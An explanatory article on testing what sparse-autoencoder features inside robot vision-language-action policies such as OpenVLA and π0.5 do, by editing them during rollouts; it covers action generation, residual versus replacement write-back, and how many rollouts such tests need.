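# Testing what features inside robot policies do by editing them during execution

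## How robot policies work and what a feature inside them is

A robot policy is a learned model that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into robot actions. Many current policies also take a written instruction. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further on recordings of robots at work. In traditional robotics, an engineer can inspect the equations that govern an arm, but when a VLA fails, the engineer has little evidence beyond the robot's visible behavior, as Grant, Zhao and Wang point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026).

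Researchers have therefore begun to look inside these policies for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that seem to represent something, such as the gripper closing. To test whether a candidate feature affects the robot's behavior, they change the feature's strength while the robot acts and compare the result with unedited attempts. Much of this work uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5 ("pi oh five"), which produce actions in very different ways.

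### How OpenVLA produces an action

OpenVLA, an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters, receives a single camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". It keeps no record of earlier images. The paper *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the model's three parts. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers), with DINOv2 supplying more of the spatial detail. A small network called the projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then processes the image vectors and the instruction as one sequence.

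A language model continues a sequence one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OpenVLA keeps this mechanism but uses some of the tokens to represent robot actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for opening or closing it. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles prevents a few outliers from widening the bins. If the training robots moved between −2 cm and +2 cm per step along some axis, one bin would cover about 0.16 mm. Llama's vocabulary has only 100 free slots for new tokens, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used tokens with tokens for the bins.

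OpenVLA then outputs seven tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Software converts the bin numbers back into a movement, the arm carries it out, a new image arrives, and the computation starts again. This loop runs about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

### How π0.5 produces an action

The robotics company Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in 2025. Construction Physics calls it widely used, though no longer the company's most advanced model. The paper *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes two connected transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models. The larger one, a vision-language backbone called PaliGemma, has about 2 billion parameters. The smaller one, called the action expert, has 300 million and only generates motion.

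When a robot is given the command "put the dishes in the sink", the backbone receives the command, images from several cameras, and the robot's joint positions written as text. It first produces a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert then turns this into motion, using information it gets from the backbone through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. In each layer of a transformer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The backbone, PaliGemma, processes the images and text once, and the system stores the keys and values from every layer. The action expert has the same number of layers, 18, and each one compares the queries of the action expert's tokens with the stored keys and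 combines the stored values in the same way. No backbone token attends to the action expert, so information flows only from the backbone to the action expert.

The output is an action chunk, a block of 50 consecutive actions. At 50 commands a second, that is one second of motion. The action expert generates it by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and moves them step by step toward a plausible action. During training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε of the same size and mix them:

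x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the actions, v = A − ε. (Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, the paper on the earlier model that introduced this design, print the difference the other way round, but their update rule needs the sign given here.) When the robot runs, nobody knows A. The system draws fresh noise and applies ten small updates:

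x(τ + 0.1) = x(τ) + 0.1 · v

For example, one number in the chunk might be a joint angle that starts as noise at 1.0, when the fitting value is 0.2. An ideal network would predict v = −0.8 at every step, and each of the ten updates would subtract 0.08, bringing the number to 0.2. A real network recomputes v at every step, and its predictions vary. The stored keys and values stay the same, so only the action expert has to run ten times.

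Newer policies use the same arrangement. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) also describes a cached backbone and a ten-step action expert. *π\*0.6* (2025) reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.6 pairs a 4-billion-parameter backbone with an 860-million-parameter action expert.

The two output formats respond differently to small changes in the activations. In π0.5, such a change usually shifts the motion slightly. OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins, and its training treats the bins as separate symbols, without encoding that bin 130 is next to bin 131. A small change may have no effect, or it may switch the output to a bin some distance away. Grant and colleagues give this as the reason small errors do more damage in OpenVLA.

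### Closed loop, and the benchmark most tests use

Both policies run in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the cameras record next, and that new image shapes the following action. For example, an arm reaching for a bowl might close its fingers a centimetre away from the right point on the rim. The grip holds, but the bowl hangs at a tilt. The next image shows a tilted bowl, which very few demonstrations contained, so the next action suits the scene slightly less well. The arm lowers the bowl to a height that would be right for a level one. The low edge strikes the plate and the bowl slides off, so the task fails even though no single action after the grasp was far wrong.

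Black and colleagues suggest that such slips grow because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy that learns only from them never learns how to recover from one. They trained π0 on rougher data as well, partly to supply examples of correction. Slips don't always grow, though. OpenVLA's developers saw the policy recover from insecure grasps on physical robots.

Errors in closed loop can also freeze a robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, disturbed OpenVLA's early layers and found that failed attempts typically slowed to near-zero movements and stayed there. When the arm doesn't move, the policy sees the same image again and outputs the same near-zero action. If the policy outputs actions in chunks, it also gets no new image until the current chunk has run out. On the physical arm in the same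 study, π0.5 ran at 30 steps a second and received a new observation every 50 steps, or about every 1.7 seconds.

Most experiments of this kind take place in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has 40 tasks in four suites of ten:

| Suite | What changes between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | where the object stands | pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate |
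| LIBERO-Object | which object to move | pick up the milk and place it in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | what to do in the scene | put the bowl on the stove |
| LIBERO-10 (or Long) | longer tasks with several steps | put two objects in the basket, one after the other |

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The simulator uses a fixed rule to check whether the attempt succeeded before the time limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that did. On one LIBERO-Spatial task, an unedited π0.5 finished in 97 of the 220 steps allowed. Across the four suites, Jin and colleagues measured average success rates of 68% for OpenVLA and about 96% for π0.5. A simulator can also restore the same starting scene, so an edited rollout can be compared fairly with an unedited one.

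High scores on LIBERO are limited evidence of general skill. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that puts a can of soup in a basket on command, but drops the soup on the floor when they move the basket five centimetres. They also cite a 2025 robustness benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, in which slight changes in object position reduced the scores of OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO tasks to 0%, and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. So a feature that seems to represent the basket in these tests could just as well represent the place where the basket always was.

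### The residual stream

Inside a transformer, every token has a running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds the result of its computation to it. The residual stream is convenient to inspect and edit because anything an earlier layer has contributed must pass through it to reach the later layers of the same transformer. The vector has 4,096 numbers in OpenVLA, 2,048 in π0.5's backbone and 1,024 in its action expert. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. To produce one action chunk, π0.5 processes 50 action tokens in each of ten updates, which gives 500 activations at each layer of the action expert.

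Each number in an activation is the output of what researchers loosely call a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it's hard to read an activation by matching each neuron to one thing, such as the gripper or the height of the arm. A common explanation, which Jin and colleagues trace to work at the AI company Anthropic, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

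Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let them hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- gripper closing: (1, 0)
- arm rising: (−0.5, 0.87)
- object near the plate: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the arm may be rising or the object may be near the plate, and we need the second neuron's activation to tell which. Even then, we can tell only if a single feature is active. If all three features are active at full strength, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

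### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on a policy's activations after the policy itself is finished. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Call the activation h. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix E and adds a learned offset b, which gives one score per feature. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

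z = TopK(Eh + b)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains. Every feature i has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their scores, plus another offset c:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ. Because only k features can contribute to ĥ, the SAE reduces this difference most when each of its directions accounts for a recurring pattern.

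In the two-neuron example, suppose the arm is rising at strength 0.8, so h = (−0.4, 0.7). An encoder that uses the three directions above, with no offset, gives scores of −0.4 for the gripper, 0.8 for the arm and −0.4 for the object. With k = 1, only the arm's score is kept, and the decoder returns 0.8 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original activation. An edit changes one of these scores before the activation goes back into the policy.

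Jin and colleagues trained their SAEs with k = 64, on activations from 50 rollouts per task. They applied the limit across a whole batch of activations, so 64 is an average and a complicated moment can use more features than a simple one. They trained a separate SAE for each layer, suite and part of the policy, so feature 21 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 21 in another. The OpenVLA SAEs had 32,768 features each, eight times the number of neurons, though at the last layer only about 8% of them ever became active. The π0.5 SAEs had only as many features as neurons, so they cannot capture the case superposition is meant to explain, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Grant and colleagues gave their SAEs four or eight times as many features as neurons.

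A feature is better understood as one workable way of describing an activation than as a part that already existed in the policy. The evidence that features are such parts is mixed. When Jin and colleagues retrained an SAE from different random starting points and ranked its features by how closely they followed events in the task, between zero and two of the top five features matched from one SAE to another. One SAE may use a single feature for a pattern that another splits among several. A feature's effect on the robot needs a separate test.

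### Active during a movement, or a cause of it

Suppose a researcher plots one feature over fifty rollouts and finds that it jumps each time the gripper closes. Several mechanisms inside the policy would produce the same plot, so the plot alone doesn't justify labeling the feature "close the gripper". Later layers might use the feature to compute the closing command. Or the feature might indicate that the fingers surround an object, while other features drive the closing based on the same image. It might even track progress through the task, since the gripper closes at about the same moment in every rollout.

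The researcher can distinguish these possibilities by setting the feature to zero just before the grasp. If the closing command depends on the feature, the gripper should stay open or close badly. If the feature only registers the position of the fingers or the time elapsed, the gripper should close as usual. Recordings are enough to show that a feature is active during a movement, but showing that it helps to cause the movement requires an intervention, which in closed loop means running complete, time-consuming rollouts.

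Recorded feature scores can predict a rollout's outcome well even when the features didn't cause it. Jin and colleagues averaged the feature scores over each OpenVLA rollout and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the rollout had succeeded. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on the suite, while guessing would score 0.5. A feature that became active after the bowl had fallen on the floor would help this classifier a great deal, even though it had no part in dropping the bowl.

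### Why words don't name action features

Researchers who study language models can quickly label a feature by finding the words it makes more likely. A language model ends with a matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and multiplying a feature's direction by that matrix shows which words the feature promotes. If "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" score highest, "capital cities" is a sensible first guess at the label. The same technique applied to activations at intermediate layers is called the logit lens. Researchers can also collect the passages of text on which a feature is most active and look for what they share.

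Neither transfers neatly to a robot. In OpenVLA, a feature may well promote particular action tokens, but the same 256 tokens serve all seven numbers of an action, so one token stands for a shift along an axis when it comes first and a gripper setting when it comes seventh. π0.5's action expert has no vocabulary, and its last layer instead outputs the direction v for a half-finished chunk of motion. Collecting the moments of strongest activity still works in principle, but those moments are camera frames and joint positions, so someone has to watch the video and judge what they have in common. Jin and colleagues also stress that a word has a meaning as soon as the model outputs it, while a robot's action acquires one, such as "put the bowl on the plate", only after many further actions have gone right.

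PaliGemma, π0.5's backbone, still has a vocabulary, so words can at least label directions inside it. In 2025, Häon and colleagues built a steering method on this idea and, according to Grant and colleagues, used it to change the speed and lift height of two other VLAs. Jin and colleagues then tried the method with π0.5 on a physical arm facing a cluster of red chips and a cluster of yellow ones. They picked six directions for red, using seed words such as "crimson" and "scarlet", and six for yellow, and used the neutral instruction "Approach the chips". The arm did not move consistently toward the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for six random directions. Naming a colour in the instruction worked better. With ten rollouts per condition, the test could have missed a weak effect, but it gives little reason to trust a direction's word label to predict how it will change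 the motion.

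## How a feature is edited while the robot runs

To change a feature's strength during a rollout, researchers attach a short piece of code, called a hook, to one layer of the policy, without changing the policy's trained weights. Each time the layer computes an activation, the hook changes it and passes the new version to the next layer. The rest of the policy runs as usual, and the robot carries out the resulting action.

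A hook runs many times in one rollout. With OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues apply it as the model produces each of an action's seven tokens, so a rollout of 100 actions contains 700 edited activations. In π0.5's action expert, the hook runs during all ten updates of a chunk and edits all 50 action tokens each time.

### One edit, step by step

Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues edit features with the same formula. The hook starts with the activation h, a trained SAE and one chosen feature, i, and does the following:

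1. It runs the SAE's encoder on h, which gives the feature scores z. Most of them are zero.
2. It makes a copy of the scores, z', in which the chosen feature's score zᵢ becomes αzᵢ. The number α is the edit strength: 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it.
3. It runs the decoder on both sets of scores and adds the difference to the original activation:

h' = h + Dec(z') − Dec(z)

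The difference is simpler than it looks. Every feature except i has the same score in z and z', so its contribution cancels, and so does the decoder's constant offset. What remains is

Dec(z') − Dec(z) = αzᵢdᵢ − zᵢdᵢ = (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ

The edit therefore moves the activation along a single direction, dᵢ, by a distance that depends on the edit strength and on how active the feature is at that moment. Suppose a feature for closing the gripper has a score of 5 during the grasp and 0.2 while the arm is travelling. With α = 1.5, the hook adds 2.5 times the feature's direction during the grasp and 0.1 times while the arm travels. The researcher can leave the hook on for the whole rollout, as Jin and colleagues do in their main experiments, and the edit will be largest when the feature is most active.

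When the feature is inactive, zᵢ is 0, so the added term is 0 whatever the value of α. This happens most of the time, because an SAE that keeps 64 of 32,768 features sets 99.8% of the scores to zero for a typical activation, including scores that just missed the cutoff. So a researcher can't use this formula to make the gripper close while the closing feature is inactive, even with α = 100. Grant and colleagues point out this limit. To introduce something the policy isn't already representing, they use a different method that adds a chosen direction regardless of the current score.

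### A worked example

Take an activation with two neurons and an SAE with two features and no offset:

- feature 1 has direction d₁ = (1, 0) and score 2
- feature 2 has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and score 1

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The real activation is h = (2.7, 0.9), so the SAE's reconstruction error is (0.1, 0.1).

To remove feature 2, the hook sets α = 0 and adds (0 − 1) × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8), which gives (2.1, 0.1). To amplify the feature by half, it sets α = 1.5 and adds 0.5 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), which gives (3.0, 1.3).

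A more obvious method would be to decode the edited scores and write the result straight back into the policy. With feature 2 removed, the scores are (2, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0). That version has lost feature 2, as intended, but it has also lost the (0.1, 0.1) that the SAE never captured. The two methods differ by the same amount at every edit strength:

| α | Edited scores | Decoder output written back | Difference added to the original |
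|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (2.0, 0.0) | (2.1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 0.9) |
| 1.5 | (2, 1.5) | (2.9, 1.2) | (3.0, 1.3) |

Writing back the decoder's output is replacement write-back. Adding only the difference is residual write-back, where "residual" refers to the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce. (The residual stream is a separate idea, though the hook often edits it.)

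In the row for α = 1, no feature has changed, yet replacement has already altered the activation. If the robot fails at α = 0, the researcher can't tell whether it failed because feature 2 was gone or because the SAE's errors had entered the policy. With residual write-back, α = 1 returns the original activation exactly, so any change in behavior at another value of α comes from the edit.

Even residual write-back leaves some of the activation in the feature's direction. To measure how far an activation extends along d₂, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in d₂ and add the products. This gives 2.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.34 for the original activation and 1.34 after the removal. Most of the remainder comes from feature 1, whose direction overlaps with d₂, and 0.14 comes from the part that the SAE missed. A later layer that responds to the direction d₂ would therefore still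 receive a signal, though a weaker one. Removing a feature means subtracting the SAE's estimate of it, which may be only part of what the policy uses.

### Making sure the edit reaches the policy

A hook can fail to affect the robot without producing an error message. In most transformer software, a layer is a single unit of code that calls its parts in order, and researchers attach the hook to that unit. The code for SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, skips the unit and calls the parts directly, so an edit to the unit's output would never enter the computation. Grant and colleagues therefore placed the hook on the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream.

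π0.5 has a similar dead end. The action expert reads the backbone's stored keys and values, and the backbone computes those for its last layer, layer 17, before that layer produces its output. The system then discards the output. Jin and colleagues left this site out of their tests because an edit there can't influence the action expert.

With either mistake, the robot would complete its tasks at the usual rate, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Grant and colleagues checked their hooks by running an intervention that should change nothing and confirming that the actions stayed identical. That check catches accidental damage, but a hook that has no effect on the policy would also pass. A better way to detect such a hook is to make a drastic change, such as setting the whole activation to zero, and see whether the actions change.

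### Does the robot still work on the reconstruction?

Before testing individual features, researchers need to know whether the SAE has captured what the policy uses. Residual write-back can't show this because it puts back everything the SAE missed, so the robot would work normally at α = 1 even if the SAE had learned nothing useful.

Jin and colleagues first run the robot with replacement write-back but without editing any features. At every step, the policy receives the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. They call the share of successful rollouts under this condition the hooked success rate. If it's close to the normal rate, the features contain enough information to do the task. If it's much lower, the features leave out or distort something the policy needs, and a test of those features could miss it.

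There is a cheaper measure that doesn't require a robot. Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the amount by which the activations vary around their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0. Jin and colleagues report both measures at 12 sites, using ten hooked rollouts for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks:

| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Hooked success |
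|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 0.982 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 0.987 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
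| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 0.984 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA's SAE at layer 16 explains 99.9% of the variance, the most of the twelve, yet the robot never completed a task with it. The SAE at layer 17 of π0.5's action expert explains 95.9%, one of the lowest scores, and the robot worked as well with it as without it. The contrast is clearer when the error is expressed as a length. The typical error of OpenVLA's SAE is about 3% of the activation's typical distance from its average (the square root of 0.001), while that of π0.5's SAE is about 20%.

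Variance explained can mislead, partly because squared error gives most weight to the neurons that vary most. If one neuron switches between −30 and +30, and another switches between −1 and +1 and determines whether the gripper closes, an SAE that reproduces only the first explains 99.9% of the total variance, but the robot can't pick anything up. Variance explained is also measured on recorded activations. Once a reconstruction error has pushed the robot into an unusual position, the policy produces activations unlike those the SAE was trained on, and the SAE may reconstruct them less well.

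OpenVLA's partial success at layer 31 is an average across four LIBERO suites whose results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points. On LIBERO-Spatial, the hooked success rate was 67%. On LIBERO-Goal, Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random starting points and tested them on the same 100 combinations of task and starting scene. The policy averaged 32% success with these SAEs, compared with 76% when unmodified. Results for the three SAEs differed by only a few points, so the loss at this site doesn't come from one unlucky training run.

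The robot's success rate with the SAE in place depends on which part of the layer the SAE replaces. When Jin and colleagues replaced only the output of layer 31's MLP on LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate was 83%, compared with 67% when they replaced the full residual stream. The MLP's output is only the last contribution to the stream, so everything from earlier layers passes through unchanged. They still chose the residual stream for their main experiments because removing features there affected the robot more.

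All later edits to OpenVLA use layer 31, the only layer where the robot could still complete a substantial share of its tasks. Residual write-back lets the unedited robot succeed at its normal rate there, but the SAE's description remains just as incomplete. If removing a feature at layer 31 changes nothing, the policy may still be using the same information from the part that the SAE missed.

### Why small errors stop OpenVLA

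Jin and colleagues trace the failure to OpenVLA's action bins. The model picks the bin with the highest score. Suppose bin 200 scores 7.1 and bin 140 scores 7.0. A reconstruction error that shifts the scores by 0.2 can give bin 140 the higher score. If each bin covers 0.16 mm, the arm ends up more than 9 mm from where the policy would have sent it. Because each token depends on those before it, an error in the first token can also spread to the other six.

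An error introduced at an early layer has more opportunity to grow. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. If a hook at layer 0 damages an activation, another 31 layers process it and can amplify the error. After layer 31, only the final conversion into token scores remains.

The failed rollouts typically ended in the stall described earlier. The unchanging camera image explains why the robot stays still once it has stopped, but not why the wrong bins so often mean "hardly move".

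Grant and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests of OpenVLA. Their SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but the robot completed no tasks when they replaced the activation at any layer except the last. On OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same language model and image encoders but outputs continuous numbers instead of bins, they report 99.2% success with an SAE in place. An earlier workshop version of the paper concludes from this comparison that discrete action tokens prevent SAE intervention.

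The comparison is good evidence that model size isn't the problem, since both versions have 7 billion parameters. But they differ in another way besides the bins. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions in a single pass, so it never feeds a wrong token back into the calculation of the next one. The bins, the token-by-token output or both could be responsible. The 99.2% is also higher than OpenVLA-OFT's average in a broader test across all 32 layers and all four LIBERO suites, which was 80.1% with an SAE and 95.4% without one. Its success rate fell when the hook was after layer 20, even though fewer layers remained to amplify the error. The hook's depth may therefore affect the two versions differently.

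### Why results for the same policy can differ

Jin and colleagues found that π0.5 worked almost normally on reconstructed activations, at 95% or better. But Grant and colleagues found that their SAEs reduced its average success from 89.9% to 81.3% across all 18 layers of the action expert, and from 86.0% to 70.3% on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10.

The two groups tested different sets of layers and used SAEs of different sizes. Grant and colleagues also allowed exactly 64 active features for each token, instead of an average of 64, and trained their SAEs only on activations from successful rollouts. It's hard to say which of these differences accounts for the gap.

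The number of active features matters, though. Grant and colleagues repeated their test at two layers of the action expert with limits of 32 and 128 active features per activation, running 240 rollouts for each. The robot succeeded in 45% of rollouts with 32 features and 85% with 128, about the same as without an SAE. The success rate with an SAE in place therefore depends on the particular SAE as well as the policy, and a low rate doesn't show that the policy can't be studied with SAEs. But allowing more features makes analysis harder, because each activation becomes a sum of more parts and researchers have more candidates to test.

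### Averaging over tokens

A researcher also has to choose how the SAE encodes π0.5's 50 action tokens. It can encode each token's activation separately, which gives 50 sets of scores, or encode the average of the 50 activations, which gives a single set that is easier to store and compare. With averaging, replacement write-back copies the same decoded vector to all 50 positions.

The averaged version discards the differences between tokens. In a one-second chunk, the first tokens might correspond to reaching for a bowl and the last ones to closing the gripper. Suppose a neuron's value is −1 in the first half of the chunk and +1 in the second. Its average is 0, so the replacement sets it to 0 for every token, and later layers can't use it to tell the two halves apart.

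Grant and colleagues compared the two approaches in five policies. Besides π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, they used X-VLA, which has about 0.9 billion parameters, and GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter policy from NVIDIA. These are average success rates with replacement write-back:

| Policy | No SAE | Each token separately | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
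| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action layers) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT completed almost no tasks when the SAE averaged tokens instead of processing them separately. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 2,500 rollouts with averaging and 1,748 of 2,500 without it. The averaging SAEs for π0.5 still explained more than 95% of the variance, so this metric again did not reveal the problem.

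Averaging did not harm the other three policies. Grant and colleagues suggest that these policies' action tokens have nearly the same activation at every position, so averaging removes little information. That would explain the results for SmolVLA and GR00T, but not why X-VLA did 30 percentage points better with averaging than without it.

Tolerance can also vary between layers of the same policy. In π0.5's backbone, averaging reduced the success rate to 0% at layers 0 to 12 and 5% at layer 13, but left it at 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues attribute this to late activations that no longer vary much by position. A simpler reason may be that a change late in the backbone affects only the keys and values of the few layers after it, so most of the action expert never receives the damaged information.

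In X-VLA, averaging across tokens is harmless for some kinds of information but destroys others. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then tried to restore it by editing activations in the part of the model that reads language. When they passed this signal through an SAE that processed each token separately, the robot completed the intended task in 54 of 90 rollouts. With averaging, it did so in 2 of 90, no better than with a random direction. Averaging discards word order and position, which matter in an instruction even if X-VLA's action tokens are nearly interchangeable.

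Differences between timesteps matter as well as differences between tokens. In a third set of SAEs, Grant and colleagues added a training goal that rewarded similar feature scores at neighboring timesteps. The scores became almost identical from one step to the next, and success fell in all five policies compared with ordinary SAEs that processed each token separately. SmolVLA's success rate, which averaging had not reduced, fell from 67.2% to 35.1%. Grant and colleagues used one published setting for the strength of this goal, so a weaker setting might reduce success less.

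Much of the harm from averaging comes from how the hook writes the result back into the policy. With residual write-back, the hook adds the same small change to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens. Grant and colleagues tested this in one matched condition for each of three policies. Success with an averaged SAE rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. The starting values for GR00T and X-VLA are far below their averages in the table, so these conditions were not typical of the two policies.

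The recovery shows that overwriting the tokens caused the collapse. It doesn't show that an averaged SAE contains what the policy needs, because residual write-back supplies the missing information from the original activation. The formula implies that the two methods differ even for an SAE that processes tokens separately, since replacement still discards whatever the SAE missed in each token. Grant and colleagues state that such an SAE would perform the same with either method, but in their own results π0.5 loses about nine points under replacement.

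The workshop version described processing tokens separately as essential. The current paper limits that conclusion to certain policies and to replacement write-back. It reports no result for π0.5, the policy with the largest collapse, using averaging and residual write-back, so it is unknown whether π0.5 would recover in the same way.

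## Why testing features is expensive and how candidates are chosen

A trained SAE has thousands of features, and to learn what one of them does to a robot, researchers have to edit it during complete rollouts. Each rollout takes a hundred or more actions but gives only one result, which may differ from one starting scene to the next. Researchers therefore use recorded activations to pick a few candidates and test only those, so any feature the selection method misses goes untested.

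### The cost of testing every feature

At OpenVLA's layer 31, about 8% of the SAE's 32,768 features ever become active, which leaves roughly 2,600 to test. Jin and colleagues run five rollouts per task for each edited feature, and a LIBERO suite has ten tasks, so testing one feature on a suite takes 50 rollouts. Testing all 2,600 would take about 131,000 rollouts for just one suite, layer and edit strength.

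Their main OpenVLA comparison took about 4,000 rollouts. They compared four methods of choosing features, testing five features per method in each of the four suites, with 50 rollouts per feature. By the same arithmetic, their π0.5 comparison took up to 19,200 rollouts, with three features per method at each of eight layers.

The number of rollouts needed to test every active feature depends heavily on the SAE. At layer 5 of π0.5's action expert, only 15% of 1,024 features ever become active. Testing those 150 or so would take about 7,600 rollouts per suite, which a well-equipped group could run. At layer 17, 97% become active, and testing them would take nearly 50,000.

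Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts on six policies, about 165,000 of them on GR00T N1.5. The study took about 10,000 hours on A100 graphics cards and produced 7.1 terabytes of data. The computation averages roughly 86 seconds per rollout, though the total also includes training more than 520 SAEs. At that rate, the 131,000 OpenVLA rollouts would occupy one card for more than four months.

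Many of those rollouts would show no change. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, success stayed the same in 54% of the concept and task combinations they tried in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that a policy often spreads the same information over several features, so the others can make up for the missing one.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Fifty rollouts per feature may sound like plenty, but they give a rough estimate. If a robot succeeds with probability p and each rollout is independent of the others, the standard error of its measured success rate over n rollouts is

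√(p(1 − p)/n)

For OpenVLA's 68% success rate and 50 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/50) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. Even if the edit did nothing, about 95% of 50-rollout tests would give a success rate between 55% and 81%.

To find out how many rollouts would reveal a real drop, from a success rate p to a lower rate q, a researcher can use the standard approximation

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

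where n is the number of rollouts with the edit, and the same number again without it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it's real. For a drop from 68% to 63%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4507/0.0025, or about 1,400. Larger drops need far fewer rollouts, as do policies that rarely fail without an edit:

| Drop to detect | Rollouts per condition, OpenVLA (68% unedited) | Rollouts per condition, π0.5 (96.4% unedited) |
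|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,400 | 360 |
| 10 points | 360 | 120 |
| 20 points | 90 | 40 |

So 50 rollouts can reveal a feature whose removal stops π0.5 from working, but they can't distinguish a modest effect on OpenVLA from chance. Jin and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over the 20 features chosen by each ranking. They compare the resulting 1,000 edited rollouts per ranking with 400 unedited ones, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points if the rollouts are independent. This is precise enough to establish the 19-point average drop they report for one ranking, but not the four- or five-point drops they report for two others.

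Testing every feature with 50 rollouts would also produce many false alarms. Even if none of the 2,600 features mattered, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 130 of them, and the most extreme would appear, by chance, to reduce success by more than 20 points. A researcher would have to retest the most promising features with new rollouts before believing any of the results.

Starting the edited and unedited rollouts from the same scenes can save a lot of work, because only scenes where one succeeds and the other fails affect the measured difference. Suppose the edit causes a failure in 7.5% of scenes and a success in another 2.5%. The success rate then drops by 5 percentage points, and about 310 pairs of rollouts are enough to detect the drop. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their evaluation, says that detecting a 20-point difference requires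 57 pairs.

Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed by less as disagreements become more common. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark on a physical arm, estimates that detecting a 5-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts. A policy and its edited version should disagree less often than two separately trained policies if the researcher controls other sources of randomness. In π0.5, those include the random noise from which each action chunk starts. If the noise differs, even two unedited rollouts from the same scene can end differently.

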